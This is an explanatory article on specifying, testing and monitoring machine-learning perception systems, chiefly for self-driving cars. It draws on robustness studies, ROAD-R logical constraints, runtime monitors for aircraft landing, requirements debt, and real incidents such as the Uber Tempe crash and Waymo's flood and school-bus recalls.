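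To measure human tolerance, the researchers altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in contrast. About 2,000 people recruited online saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers then sorted the pictures by how much they had visually changed and looked for the amount of change at which people did significantly worse than on the originals.

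For frost, this point was 0.84, so the model's accuracy must not fall when frost causes a visual change of 0.84 or less. A second type of requirement, consistency, is that the model should give the same answer before and after the change, whether or not the answer is right. Engineers can test this without labelling any images. The consistency limit for frost was 0.91. People tolerated much less distortion of colour, with a limit of 0.48 for both types of requirement.

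Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers and report that their method found weaknesses that existing tests missed. They describe one test in detail, of a widely used network called ResNet50 with noise added to the images. Its accuracy was 0.45 percentage points lower on the noisy images. To pass, a model has to show with 95 per cent confidence that its accuracy has not fallen, but here the upper limit of the estimated loss was

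0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

or about 1.5 percentage points. ResNet50 failed, and it also narrowly failed the test of consistency. Since the measured loss is smaller than its own standard error of 0.61 points, the test doesn't prove that noise harmed the model. It only failed to rule this out. The classifiers are also old by now, so the method is of more lasting interest than their scores.

A team using this method still needs a separate requirement for accuracy on unaltered images, because the method only compares a model's performance on altered images with its own performance on the originals. Hu and colleagues give an example of a model that passes even though it recognises only a third of the images, because it does so both before and after a change in brightness. The limits also apply only to the task and the kind of image that people judged. For a collection of much smaller pictures,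 the frost limit for accuracy was 0.61 instead of 0.84. To set limits for the traffic-light recogniser, its developers would have to show people pictures of signals for longer than a fifth of a second, because drivers look for longer than that. If people can't read a distant signal in fog, the method does not require the recogniser to read it, even if the car needs to know the colour to stop in time.

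### Partial specifications

Developers can also specify the right behaviour for some inputs and leave the rest open. A partial specification of a model f has the form

A(x) ⇒ B(f(x))

A requirement can specify that whenever an input x satisfies condition A, the output must satisfy condition B. *RBT4DNN* (2025), which presents a method for testing neural networks, gives this example: if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the learned component shall not accelerate. This rule doesn't determine how hard the car should brake, or what it should do when the road is clear. It is therefore far from complete in Salay and Czarnecki's sense, which would require exactly one output for every input, but any component that breaks it is wrong.

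Testing a requirement takes images that satisfy its condition, but nobody can define a condition such as "in the same lane" in terms of pixels. *RBT4DNN* uses software that learns from the training data which visual features go with the words in a requirement. This makes the requirement testable without a formal definition, but the test is unreliable if the software links the words to the wrong features.

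If a rule concerns quantities such as speed and distance, engineers can enforce or prove compliance as well as test for it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives mathematical conditions for the safe commands of a neural network that controls a car driving straight ahead on a motorway. While the car is driving, a program can block any command that violates these conditions. Alternatively, engineers can prove in advance that the network never gives such a command. Neither approach helps if the perception component reports the wrong distance.

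### ROAD-R: rules that models did not learn

Developers may not think to write down a rule as obvious as that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A model that has seen thousands of traffic lights ought to have learned it. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models do learn such rules from data.

The researchers started with 22 videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a car. People had drawn a box around each road user and traffic light and chosen labels for it from a list of 41, which describe what it is, what it is doing and where. The researchers then wrote 243 logical constraints on these labels. Of these, 214 state that two labels exclude each other. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) quotes two of them in plain language: a motorbike cannot be a bus, and a traffic light cannot turn left. Other constraints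 require a label to be present. For instance, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist.

With 41 labels, there are 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion, possible combinations. The constraints permit 4,985,868 of them, about one in 440,000. According to Giunchiglia and colleagues, writing the constraints took negligible effort compared with labelling the videos.

The researchers kept only constraints that every label in the data satisfied. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because people don't always do so. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some boxes had both labels by mistake. The training data therefore violated none of the 243 constraints.

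All six trained models nevertheless violated at least one constraint in more than 90 per cent of their predictions. A model gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and developers choose the threshold above which the label counts. The result held at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Every model labelled some traffic lights as both red and green. One of the more accurate models broke more constraints than a less accurate one, so higher accuracy did not guarantee consistency.

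The 90 per cent figure is less serious than it sounds, because many of the violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictions. Two of the constraints require every box to have a type of road user or traffic light, and every road user to have a location, so a prediction with no labels breaks both. The violation rate rose to 99 per cent at the highest threshold, where models return the fewest labels, and a typical prediction broke about two constraints. A missing label can still be dangerous, but it is a different fault from labelling a light both red and green.

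The six models date from 2022 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current detectors. But the same errors can occur in any model that scores each label separately, because nothing in its design keeps the labels consistent. Training on examples alone did not ensure consistency in these six models.

The same problem occurs in medical prediction. A patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than their risk within five. In *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023), Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues used records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to train a separate model for each period from one to ten years. Because each model learned about only one period, none could learn the rule that connects them. With two simple types of model, the predicted risk fell at least once as the period grew longer for about 20 per cent of patients.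 With neural networks and another complex type, this happened for more than 99 per cent.

### What enforcing the constraints changed

The ROAD-R researchers tried two ways of using the constraints. The first was to add a penalty during training:

L = α × [(1 − t(r₁)) + (1 − t(r₂)) + … + (1 − t(r₂₄₃))]

Here t(rᵢ) measures how well the scores satisfy constraint i, from 0 to 1, and α sets the weight of the penalty. In the version that worked best for the top model, the constraint "not red or not green" has the value

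t = min(1, (1 − red) + (1 − green))

If the model scores red at 0.9 and green at 0.8, t is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and the penalty is 0.7α. Training then pushes at least one of the scores down.

The other way was to correct the model's output. A program searched for the permitted combination of labels closest to the prediction. Accuracy fell slightly for all six models when the program changed as few labels as possible, but never fell when it prioritised changing labels on which the model was unreliable or had low confidence. The correction took about a thousandth of a second and, by design, removed every violation.

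Without constraints, the best model scored 30.78 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection accuracy. The training penalty raised this to 31.78, and adding the correction raised it to 31.81. The penalty alone did not significantly reduce the number of violations, but the correction eliminated them. Developers who need a guarantee have to enforce the rule on the output, because training with the rule only makes the model more likely to follow it.

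A consistent output can still be wrong. Suppose a red light receives a score of 0.6 for red and 0.7 for green, and the model is usually equally reliable for both colours. The correction removes the label "red" because that is the smaller change, so the car receives only the label "green". This hides the contradiction, which would have shown that something was wrong. It would be safer for the car to treat such a prediction as "colour unknown", slow down, and record how often this happens.

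Later researchers have tried to obtain the rules with less effort and test them more thoroughly. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a method for traffic signs in which software derives the rules from features such as shape and colour, then adds them to the training penalty. This saves work, but the derived rules can miss things the cameras never recorded, which a person could still write rules about. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) uses part of the ROAD-R data to examine whether slight changes to an image make networks break constraints they had satisfied.

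### Equal scores, different models

Constraints cover only what people can put into words, and developers usually judge the rest by a model's overall test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed why that score is not enough. It compared models that were trained by the same process and had practically the same score on ordinary test data, and found that they performed differently in stress tests, which each probe one particular condition or kind of change.

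The researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many models can fit the same training data and reach the same test score but behave differently elsewhere. Training starts from random parameter values, so which of these models a team gets can depend on chance.

Suppose two versions of the traffic-light recogniser both misread 20 of 10,000 test images, about 41 of which show snow. The first misreads 2 of the snow images and the second 18, so their error rates in snow are 5 and 44 per cent. A team that looks only at the total number of errors has no reason to prefer either version.

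If snow is on the list of cases, the team can set a limit for it and reject a version that fails to meet it. Variation left to learning has no such limit, and the model may not have learned to handle it. Testing on more images of the same kind will make the score more precise but won't show whether the model has learned this. The developers can train several versions and compare their answers on unusual images. If versions with equal scores disagree in some condition, that condition is a good candidate for a written requirement. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the versions learned from the same data and may share the same mistake.

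Underspecification also affects updates. When a team retrains the recogniser to fix a fault in fog, the new version may perform worse in low sun even if its overall score stays the same. The team therefore has to repeat the tests for every case after each retraining, including those unrelated to the fault.

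## Guarding against situations the analysis missed

If the team never listed snow as a situation, the requirements won't include a limit on errors in snow. Developers can keep searching for missed situations, but they can't know when they have found them all. To guard against the ones they miss, they also need programmed checks on the model's output, monitoring, a gradual release and a routine for revising the requirements.

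### Programmed overrides

AIST considers it impractical to guarantee that a learned component always operates safely. In many finished systems, it says, safety depends on conventional software around the component. For the vehicle with the traffic-light recogniser, a programmer could write a function that brakes whenever the radar detects traffic crossing the junction, even if the recogniser reports green. As long as the radar works, this function brakes whether the recogniser's error comes from low sun, a flickering lamp or a cause that nobody has thought of.

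Such a check usually has to use different information from the model. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) points out that there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex visual tasks. A programmer therefore can't write a second recogniser and compare the two results, but can check the model's output against radar, a map or the physical limits of the vehicle.

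In its first and third editions, AIST lets developers who use this design set the component's required safety level one level below that of the whole system. The reduction applies only if conventional software monitors the component's output and corrects it, for example by overwriting it, and developers have assured the quality of that software by conventional methods. A second neural network would not qualify. If a functional safety standard already applies to the risk of physical harm, the analysis under that standard takes priority. Even with this reduction, AIST does not expect developers to assign either of its two highest levels to a learned component, and they should redesign the system instead.

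Components at a lower safety level require less analysis. AIST's fourth edition requires developers of a component at safety level 1 to search earlier studies for relevant conditions and to use a method such as fault tree analysis. At the next level down, 0.2, it requires neither. The override then replaces part of the search for situations, so it has to work in the situations that a longer search would have found.

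AIST's conditions require a check of good quality, but they do not require it to fail in different situations from the model. AIST's upper levels correspond roughly to those of IEC 61508, where each level permits one-tenth the rate of dangerous failures of the level below. By that measure, a check justifies lowering the model's required level by one if it stops at least nine in ten of the model's dangerous errors.

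Suppose the recogniser reports green for one red signal in 1,000, and the check catches 99 per cent of these errors. If the check works equally well whatever caused the error, only one red signal in 100,000 gets past both. But suppose low sun causes half of the errors, and the check relies on the same camera and is blinded too. Then about one red signal in 2,000 gets past both, and the check has only halved the danger. More generally, if a share s of the model's errors falls into a blind spot that the check shares, the relief requires

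s + (1 − s) × 0.01 ≤ 0.1

which gives s ≤ 0.09. Even a check that catches 99 per cent of all other errors doesn't justify the relief if more than about 9 per cent of the model's errors lie in the shared blind spot.

A shared sensor is the most obvious cause of a shared blind spot, but a shared list of conditions has the same effect. If the team left building sites off the list, it has tested neither the model nor the check there. The relief is also unjustified if the check covers only some of the possible harm. The radar function stops the car from driving into cross traffic when the recogniser reports green for a red signal, but does nothing when the recogniser reports red for a green signal and the car brakes in front of a lorry. An override also needs a safe action to fall back on. Sudden braking can be fatal, as the SMIRK team recognised when it set a limit on false detections.

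### Three kinds of runtime monitor

An override blocks particular dangerous actions, while a runtime monitor checks whether the system should currently rely on the model at all. Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three kinds by what they examine.

An operating-domain monitor compares measured conditions with written limits. For example, a car could measure visibility and stop using the recogniser when fog reduces visibility below 100 metres. Such monitors mostly follow fixed rules, so engineers can verify them like conventional software.

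An out-of-distribution detector monitors for unfamiliar inputs by comparing each input with the training data. It can flag a foggy image without a rule about fog, because the image has less contrast than those the model was trained on.

An output monitor checks the model's results or intermediate values for signs of error, such as a signal that changes from red to green and back within a tenth of a second. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring and distinguish it from detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

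### A comparison on aircraft landing

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a neural network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, detected one that wasn't there, or located the runway too inaccurately.

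The operating-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against six ranges, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll angle of at most 10 degrees either way. The unfamiliar-input monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with the training data. To build the output monitor, the researchers took the values that the network's last layer produced for correct detections in the training images, grouped them and enclosed each group in a box. The monitor rejected results whose values lay outside all the boxes.

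The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all test images. The last column is calculated from them and gives the network's error rate on the images that the monitors let through.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
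| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Outputs | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors rejected almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds complement each other, since the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But the monitors also rejected 41 per cent of all images, and the network was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the rest. The first two monitors did little better than chance. The operating-domain monitor, for example, rejected 20.5 per cent of images and caught errors in 4.6 per cent of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors in 4.1 per cent. The output monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

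This is partly because a monitor of the operating domain is meant to reject every image from outside the domain, including those the network reads correctly, and the study counts these rejections as a drawback.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered the test images in five ways, each at three strengths, and left the position data unchanged. The monitor of the operating domain could not detect any of these changes, so they tested only the other two. With heavy artificial fog, the network without monitors was wrong on 29.3 per cent of images. The monitor of unfamiliar inputs let through errors on only 1.2 per cent of images, but it rejected nearly 95 per cent of all images, most of which the network had read correctly. The output monitor let through errors on 21.3 per cent. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images. The monitor of unfamiliar inputs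 rejected every image, while the output monitor caught only about one error in 17.

A medium-strength blur like that of frosted glass raised the network's error rate to 38.6 per cent, but the monitor of unfamiliar inputs rejected 19.4 per cent of the images, practically the same share as without any blur. The blur evidently changes brightness, saturation, entropy and edges too little for the monitor to detect it. The monitor needs no list of weather conditions, but someone still had to choose these four properties.

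Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the three kinds, and the network is small and from an older family. Better monitors would reject fewer correct results. The study also judged each image separately, whereas a landing system could combine many images from one approach. The researchers conclude that their monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

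### Monitors need the description that may be incomplete

A monitor of the operating domain can detect that the system has left the described domain, but not that the description is incomplete. If nobody has listed flickering LED lamps, for example, the monitor has no limit to check and probably no sensor that measures flicker. The underlying difficulty, according to Dario and colleagues, is that engineers mostly choose machine learning because they can't specify the operating domain well. The description the monitor depends on is therefore likely to be weakest in the applications that need monitoring most.

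The landing study had a milder version of the problem. Its written operating domain required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the image collection came with no weather data, so the monitor checked only position and attitude and didn't detect the fog in the second experiment. Only 64 per cent of the collection's 12,212 training images lay within the domain's position and attitude ranges, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

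Developers can improve the description by deriving it from possible harms. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. The method starts from hazards such as hitting a pedestrian hidden by an object, uses fault trees to find the contributing conditions, and gives each condition numerical limits. For example, the worst of five classes of fog begins when visibility drops below 60 metres. While the car drives, a probabilistic model combines the measured conditions with uncertainty about the data and the neural network to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is. The car can then slow down as confidence falls, instead of abruptly ceasing to rely on the detector. However, the method only accounts for conditions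 included in the fault tree.

The other two kinds of monitor reduce this dependence without removing it. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might react to a new kind of signal missing from the written list, if the signal changes something the detector measures. It will not react to a situation that was in the training data with the wrong label. An output monitor can detect that a lamp seems to go on and off, but only if someone expected that the model's output might flicker and programmed a rule for it, or if the model's internal values look unusual. Engineers can use these alarms as hints of a missing attribute, even where the alarms are too unreliable to control the car.

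### Trials and staged release

Overrides and monitors don't cover everything, so developers also need to encounter unlisted situations while few people are exposed to them. The process AIST describes begins with a trial phase, in which the company ordering a component and the company building it clarify the requirements and check whether the task is feasible. They should agree beforehand on when the trial ends and what it must deliver, such as a list of risks, performance targets and a test plan. AIST warns that if they drop or weaken these goals, the trial may merge into the main development and the component's eventual quality becomes uncertain. It expects the company ordering the component to bear this risk.

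A useful exit criterion for missed situations would be that the team has analysed every intervention by a human supervisor and that the last 1,000 hours of driving produced no new attribute. But if no new situation appears in n hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n per hour, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 hours without a new situation, a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 10 hours a day could still meet about three a day. Five cars could meet up to about one a week, which gives the team time to examine each one before adding more cars. The calculation holds only if the cars drive in the same conditions as before, so 1,000 hours in summer would not show how often new situations arise in snow.

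Companies can also restrict where and when the system operates at first, as several robotaxi operators do. Of the 36 combinations of colour, time and weather, a vehicle that drives only by day and never in snow or fog faces 12. Adding night driving doubles this to 24. Each extension needs a new round of analysis, since night driving also brings headlights, reflections and drunk pedestrians. A restriction works only if the vehicle can detect when conditions fall outside it and respond safely, for example when snow begins halfway through a journey. This again requires a monitor and a planned response.

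In AIST's model of staged operation, the required safety level rises when people stop supervising the system. If an error could cause a serious injury, AIST assigns safety level 1 where people monitoring the system can prevent the injury, and only 0.2 where a person checks or operates everything. If nobody can prevent it, developers must derive the level from a functional safety standard. AIST therefore wants quality targets to change whenever the form of operation does. For example, a team that removes the safety driver needs new targets, based on an analysis that wasn't necessary while the driver was there.

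Supervised trials can also conceal missed situations. If a driver brakes early because the car seems not to have detected a signal, this prevents the failure that would have revealed the problem. The team needs to record such interventions and replay them in simulation to see what the car would have done.

After release, developers depend on what the system records. The fourth edition of AIST's guideline adds a separate quality property for this, under which developers continuously collect operating information and keep it for analysis and as evidence. The first edition already required developers to maintain quality by responding to changes in the environment and preventing updates from making the model worse. The fourth also requires them to respond to changes in the system itself that affect its inputs, which would include scratches building up on a camera lens.

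Developers have to plan these records early. AIST suggests that the companies involved agree on which environmental data they could not fully capture during development, and build functions to record them. Privacy rules may forbid keeping some images, and AIST warns that the whole argument for the system's quality can collapse if it relies on data that turn out to be unavailable in operation. A car that stores images only when a monitor raises an alarm will miss errors that no monitor detects, so the team should also store a random sample of images from ordinary driving.

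### How a field finding changes the requirements

Suppose the records show that several cars braked late at red signals on sunny days. In each case the recogniser alternated between "red" and "no lamp lit". Engineers find that all the signals had LED lamps and that the camera's short exposure sometimes fell between two flashes.

The team first adds lamp type, with the values LED and filament bulb, to its seven existing attributes. This doubles the number of possible combinations from 648 to 1,296. Pairwise coverage now requires 40 more pairs, since each lamp type has to occur with each of the 20 existing values. The 18 cases in the earlier table are still enough if the team assigns LED lamps to some and filament bulbs to the others. At least one LED case should be a red signal in clear daylight, because that is where the cars failed.

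The team then needs data. Its old images may contain thousands of LED signals, but nobody labelled them as such. A city's register of signals might supply the lamp type for many locations. The existing labels may also be wrong for the new purpose. If people labelled an image taken between two flashes as "no lamp lit", they followed the old rule, but the car needs to know that the signal is red. AIST points out that developers have to reorganise their data whenever requirements or labelling rules change, and should plan time for this.

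The next step is to add a test that uses short sequences of images and measures how soon the recogniser reports red, because an LED lamp between flashes looks the same in a single image as a lamp that is switched off. The requirement then changes from reporting the correct colour in each image to reporting it within, for example, three-tenths of a second.

Finally, the team has to recheck requirements that seemed unrelated to LED lamps. A longer exposure captures the flashes but blurs images from a moving car, so the team has to test the limits for distant signals again. If the recogniser combines several images instead, it reacts later when a signal changes, which affects the braking distance. The programmed override and the monitors need the same review if they use the camera. The team should also look for other lights that can flicker, such as electronic speed limit signs and the brake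 lights of other cars.

According to AIST, users in industry may find it hard to accept an updated component that fails on an input it used to handle correctly, even if the new version is better on average. AIST's middle level of requirements therefore has developers test each retrained model on the original test data before release and decide in advance which losses they would accept. If the system retrains itself during operation, nobody tests the update before it takes effect, so AIST suggests limiting the range of possible outputs or returning to an earlier model when performance falls. Limiting outputs is a poor fit for a traffic-light recogniser, because "green" is always within the permitted range, even when it is wrong.

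Software can derive some revisions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use simulated drives of the parking system to refine the limits of its operating domain. An algorithm learns a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, from the conditions in which the system did and did not stay safe. People have to review the resulting rules. For example, in one branch, for high speed and heavy rain, visibility of up to 2,615 metres is inside the domain, but better visibility, up to 4,828 metres, is outside (if the figure for fog is visibility in metres, as in their list of limits). An engineer would not write such a rule, which may reflect a small number of simulated drives in that branch. The method also can only adjust limits on conditions already listed, so it would never have added lamp type.

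### Requirements debt

Revising requirements takes longer than retraining a model, so a team under pressure may release the new model before updating its requirements. Software engineers call the extra work that such shortcuts create later technical debt. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, apply the idea to requirements that are incomplete, inconsistent or out of date. They report holding 16 interviews of about an hour each between March and June 2025, with 13 practitioners and 3 researchers from 13 automotive companies and 3 research institutes.

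The analysis describes several ways in which written requirements fall behind the system. In semantic drift, retraining or new functions change the model's behaviour, so the requirements no longer describe what it does. A component that once detected pedestrians may now also predict where they will walk, with no written requirement for how far ahead or how accurately. A validation backlog builds up when updates arrive faster than engineers can test them. In assurance lag, the hazard analysis and safety evidence still refer to an earlier version of the system or of a standard. New sensors can also invalidate requirements for several other components, for example when a camera's range or resolution changes.

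Regional differences increase the number of requirements documents. An engineering manager said in an interview that companies used to deal only with the tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, but that individual countries were now beginning to adapt them. If a company keeps a separate set of requirements for each market, it has to add a discovery such as the flickering lamps to every set.

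Saeeda and Abraham expect outdated acceptance criteria, gaps in tests, rework and delayed certification to follow. For missed situations, the most serious consequence is that an organisation can discover one and then lose track of it. Suppose an engineer fixes the LED problem by adding images and retraining, but never adds lamp type to the list of attributes. Two years later, another team builds a new training set from that list. The team has no reason to include LED signals, and its test data won't reveal the omission.

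The study is better evidence that such mechanisms exist than of how common or harmful they are. It did not measure how far any company's requirements lagged behind its models, or trace an accident or a failed test to the lag. It concentrates on the Swedish car industry, and Saeeda and Abraham say that their results are not statistically generalisable. They report 13 companies, but their list of interviewees includes only 11, because Volvo and Zenseact each appear twice.

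The researchers also infer more than many of their printed quotations support. Interviewees describe changes in sensors, software and customers' wishes, but the researchers often supply the link from those changes to debt. They say that interviewees also described postponed validation and gaps in documentation, but few of the printed quotations mention either. The category on outdated verification rests on one interviewee's prediction that computing will move "from binaries into quantum". Two researchers coded the interviews independently and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that they applied the categories consistently, but the causes they infer could still be wrong.

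Saeeda and Abraham regard requirements debt as a by-product of rapid innovation rather than a failure of management. That is generous to managers, who decide whether a model may go into a car before its requirements are up to date. The remedies they propose are management tools. A company can keep a register of postponed tests and known gaps, link each version of a model to its data and requirements, and update the safety case whenever it retrains. For the LED problem, the register might record that the list of attributes lacks lamp type, that the tests for distant signals predate the new exposure setting, and who has to close both gaps before the next release. The register should also include any relief that the team claimed for a programmed override. If a new version of the override starts using the recogniser's camera, the two may share a blind spot, and the team has to justify the lower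 level again.

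## Situations missed in analysis and found in operation

The flickering lamps are an invented example, but companies have found real omissions this way. Waymo has reported several to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report, even if the defect is in software and it owns every affected car. Waymo's reports give the number of vehicles, the faulty behaviour, the dates of its main decisions and the remedy.

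Waymo does not disclose its internal requirements in these reports. In those on school buses, floods and roadworks, it also left the field for the defect's cause blank. Readers can learn what the cars did, but they have to infer whether the engineers wrote no requirement, the wrong one, or the right one and then built software that failed to meet it.

It helps to identify what was missed in each case. The developers of the traffic-light recogniser miss a situation if they never think of temporary signals at building sites. They miss a response if they list unlit signals but never decide what the car should do at one. They miss a variant if they test temporary signals on poles but not on trailers. They miss a priority if they require the car to stop at red and to make way for ambulances, but don't decide which comes first when an ambulance is stuck behind the car at a red light.

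### A pedestrian away from any crossing

A missed situation from 2018 is the best documented because accident investigators were able to examine the design. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point where there was no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

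The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was going about 44 mph (71 km/h). At that speed a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, far more than it needs to stop. But the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's path. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not allow for pedestrians who cross a road away from a crossing.

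The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited another second, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent braking for false alarms. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, so no separate function could correct the mistake.

The missing situation helps explain why the car didn't brake in time, but the NTSB gave the probable cause as the inattention of the supervising driver, who was looking at a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

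Uber's engineers could have anticipated, without any data, that a pedestrian might cross the road somewhere other than a crossing. Crossing location is an obvious attribute, with "at a crossing" and "elsewhere" as its values. Obstacle analysis would also have revealed this possibility, because engineers who negate the assumption that pedestrians use crossings have to consider people who don't. The ROAD-R researchers left out a rule about crossings because pedestrians don't always use them.

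### Eye screening in rooms that were too bright

Analysis can miss a situation as ordinary as a bright room. Google developed a model that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In earlier tests on stored images, the model had been about as accurate as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on how nurses used it at 11 clinics in Thailand.

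A sharp photograph of the retina requires a wide pupil, and therefore a dark room. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that the nurses could darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Poor light had always been a nuisance for the nurses, but a specialist can often draw a conclusion from an imperfect photograph.

Google had deliberately chosen the cautious response of refusing to grade poor images. In these clinics, refusals caused problems that a test on stored images could not reveal. Nurses had to refer the patient to a specialist, sometimes at a distant hospital, even when they could see nothing wrong in the photograph. If each patient has one image per eye, a refusal rate of 21 per cent affects between 21 and 42 per cent of patients, depending on how often both of a patient's images are refused. Some nurses discouraged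 patients from taking part because they expected needless journeys.

The system also needed an internet connection to send the images for grading. At one clinic, the connection failed for two hours, and the nurses screened about 100 patients instead of 200.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the model met its specification S, but the domain assumptions D, which included dark rooms and a reliable connection, were false. A visit to a few of the clinics before the trial probably would have revealed this, but more retina photographs of the usual quality would not have.

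### Water that the car detected

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo car that, on 20 April 2026, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car continued into it at reduced speed. The road was in San Antonio, Texas, and nobody was hurt, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

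Waymo says that, because of the defect, a car may slow down but not stop for floodwater on higher-speed roads. Somebody had evidently considered floods, since the software could detect them, but the response was missing or wrong. The car in San Antonio would have passed a test of perception alone.

Waymo's wording suggests that its cars already stopped for deep water on slower roads, though the company does not say so. Stopping distance may explain why the two kinds of road would differ. A car that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph, but only 21 metres from 25 mph. On the faster road, the software has to judge the water from much further away, where a deep flood may look much like a wet surface. Engineers might reasonably have the car slow down first and decide later, but they would then also have to specify what it does if it gets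 there and still can't tell how deep the water is.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of floods on higher-speed roads. It counted this as an interim remedy for all 3,791 affected vehicles, and was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

The interim remedy narrows the operating domain but doesn't fix the faulty response. It was quick to apply, and it protects passengers as long as Waymo can predict where the water will be. But a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, when no weather-based restriction would keep the cars away.

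### School buses and the duty to make way

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove past while the arm was still out. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

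Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up what it classes as priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. Then a new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the path.

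Two requirements that are each sensible can produce this behaviour. Let B mean that a school bus is showing its red lights or stop arm, and let P mean that the software predicts that the car is obstructing a priority vehicle:

B ⇒ stay stationary

P ⇒ move on

The requirements contradict each other only when B and P are both true. Before the change, this evidently happened rarely or never, so nobody would have noticed which requirement won. The new prediction method made P true while the car was waiting. Waymo's remedy amounts to replacing the second requirement with

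P and not B ⇒ move on

so that making way no longer takes precedence over waiting for the bus. The formulas are a reconstruction. Waymo describes the behaviour and the remedy, but not whether its engineers had ever written down an order between the two aims.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release with the new prediction method, which Waymo deploys broadly in mid-September |
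| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on before the bus retracts its stop arm. Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
| October | NHTSA begins an investigation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses. Waymo's engineers find the cause described above |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a correction outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars in stages |
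| 2 December | Waymo decides on a recall, and files the report on 10 December |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the correction worked |

Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring, without a complaint or a police citation. It knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions.

NHTSA's first investigation concerned an incident in Atlanta in which a driverless Waymo car drove past a school bus's extended crossing arm and stop arm while students were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

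In a letter to Waymo titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, the Austin Independent School District in Texas listed 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one of them, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

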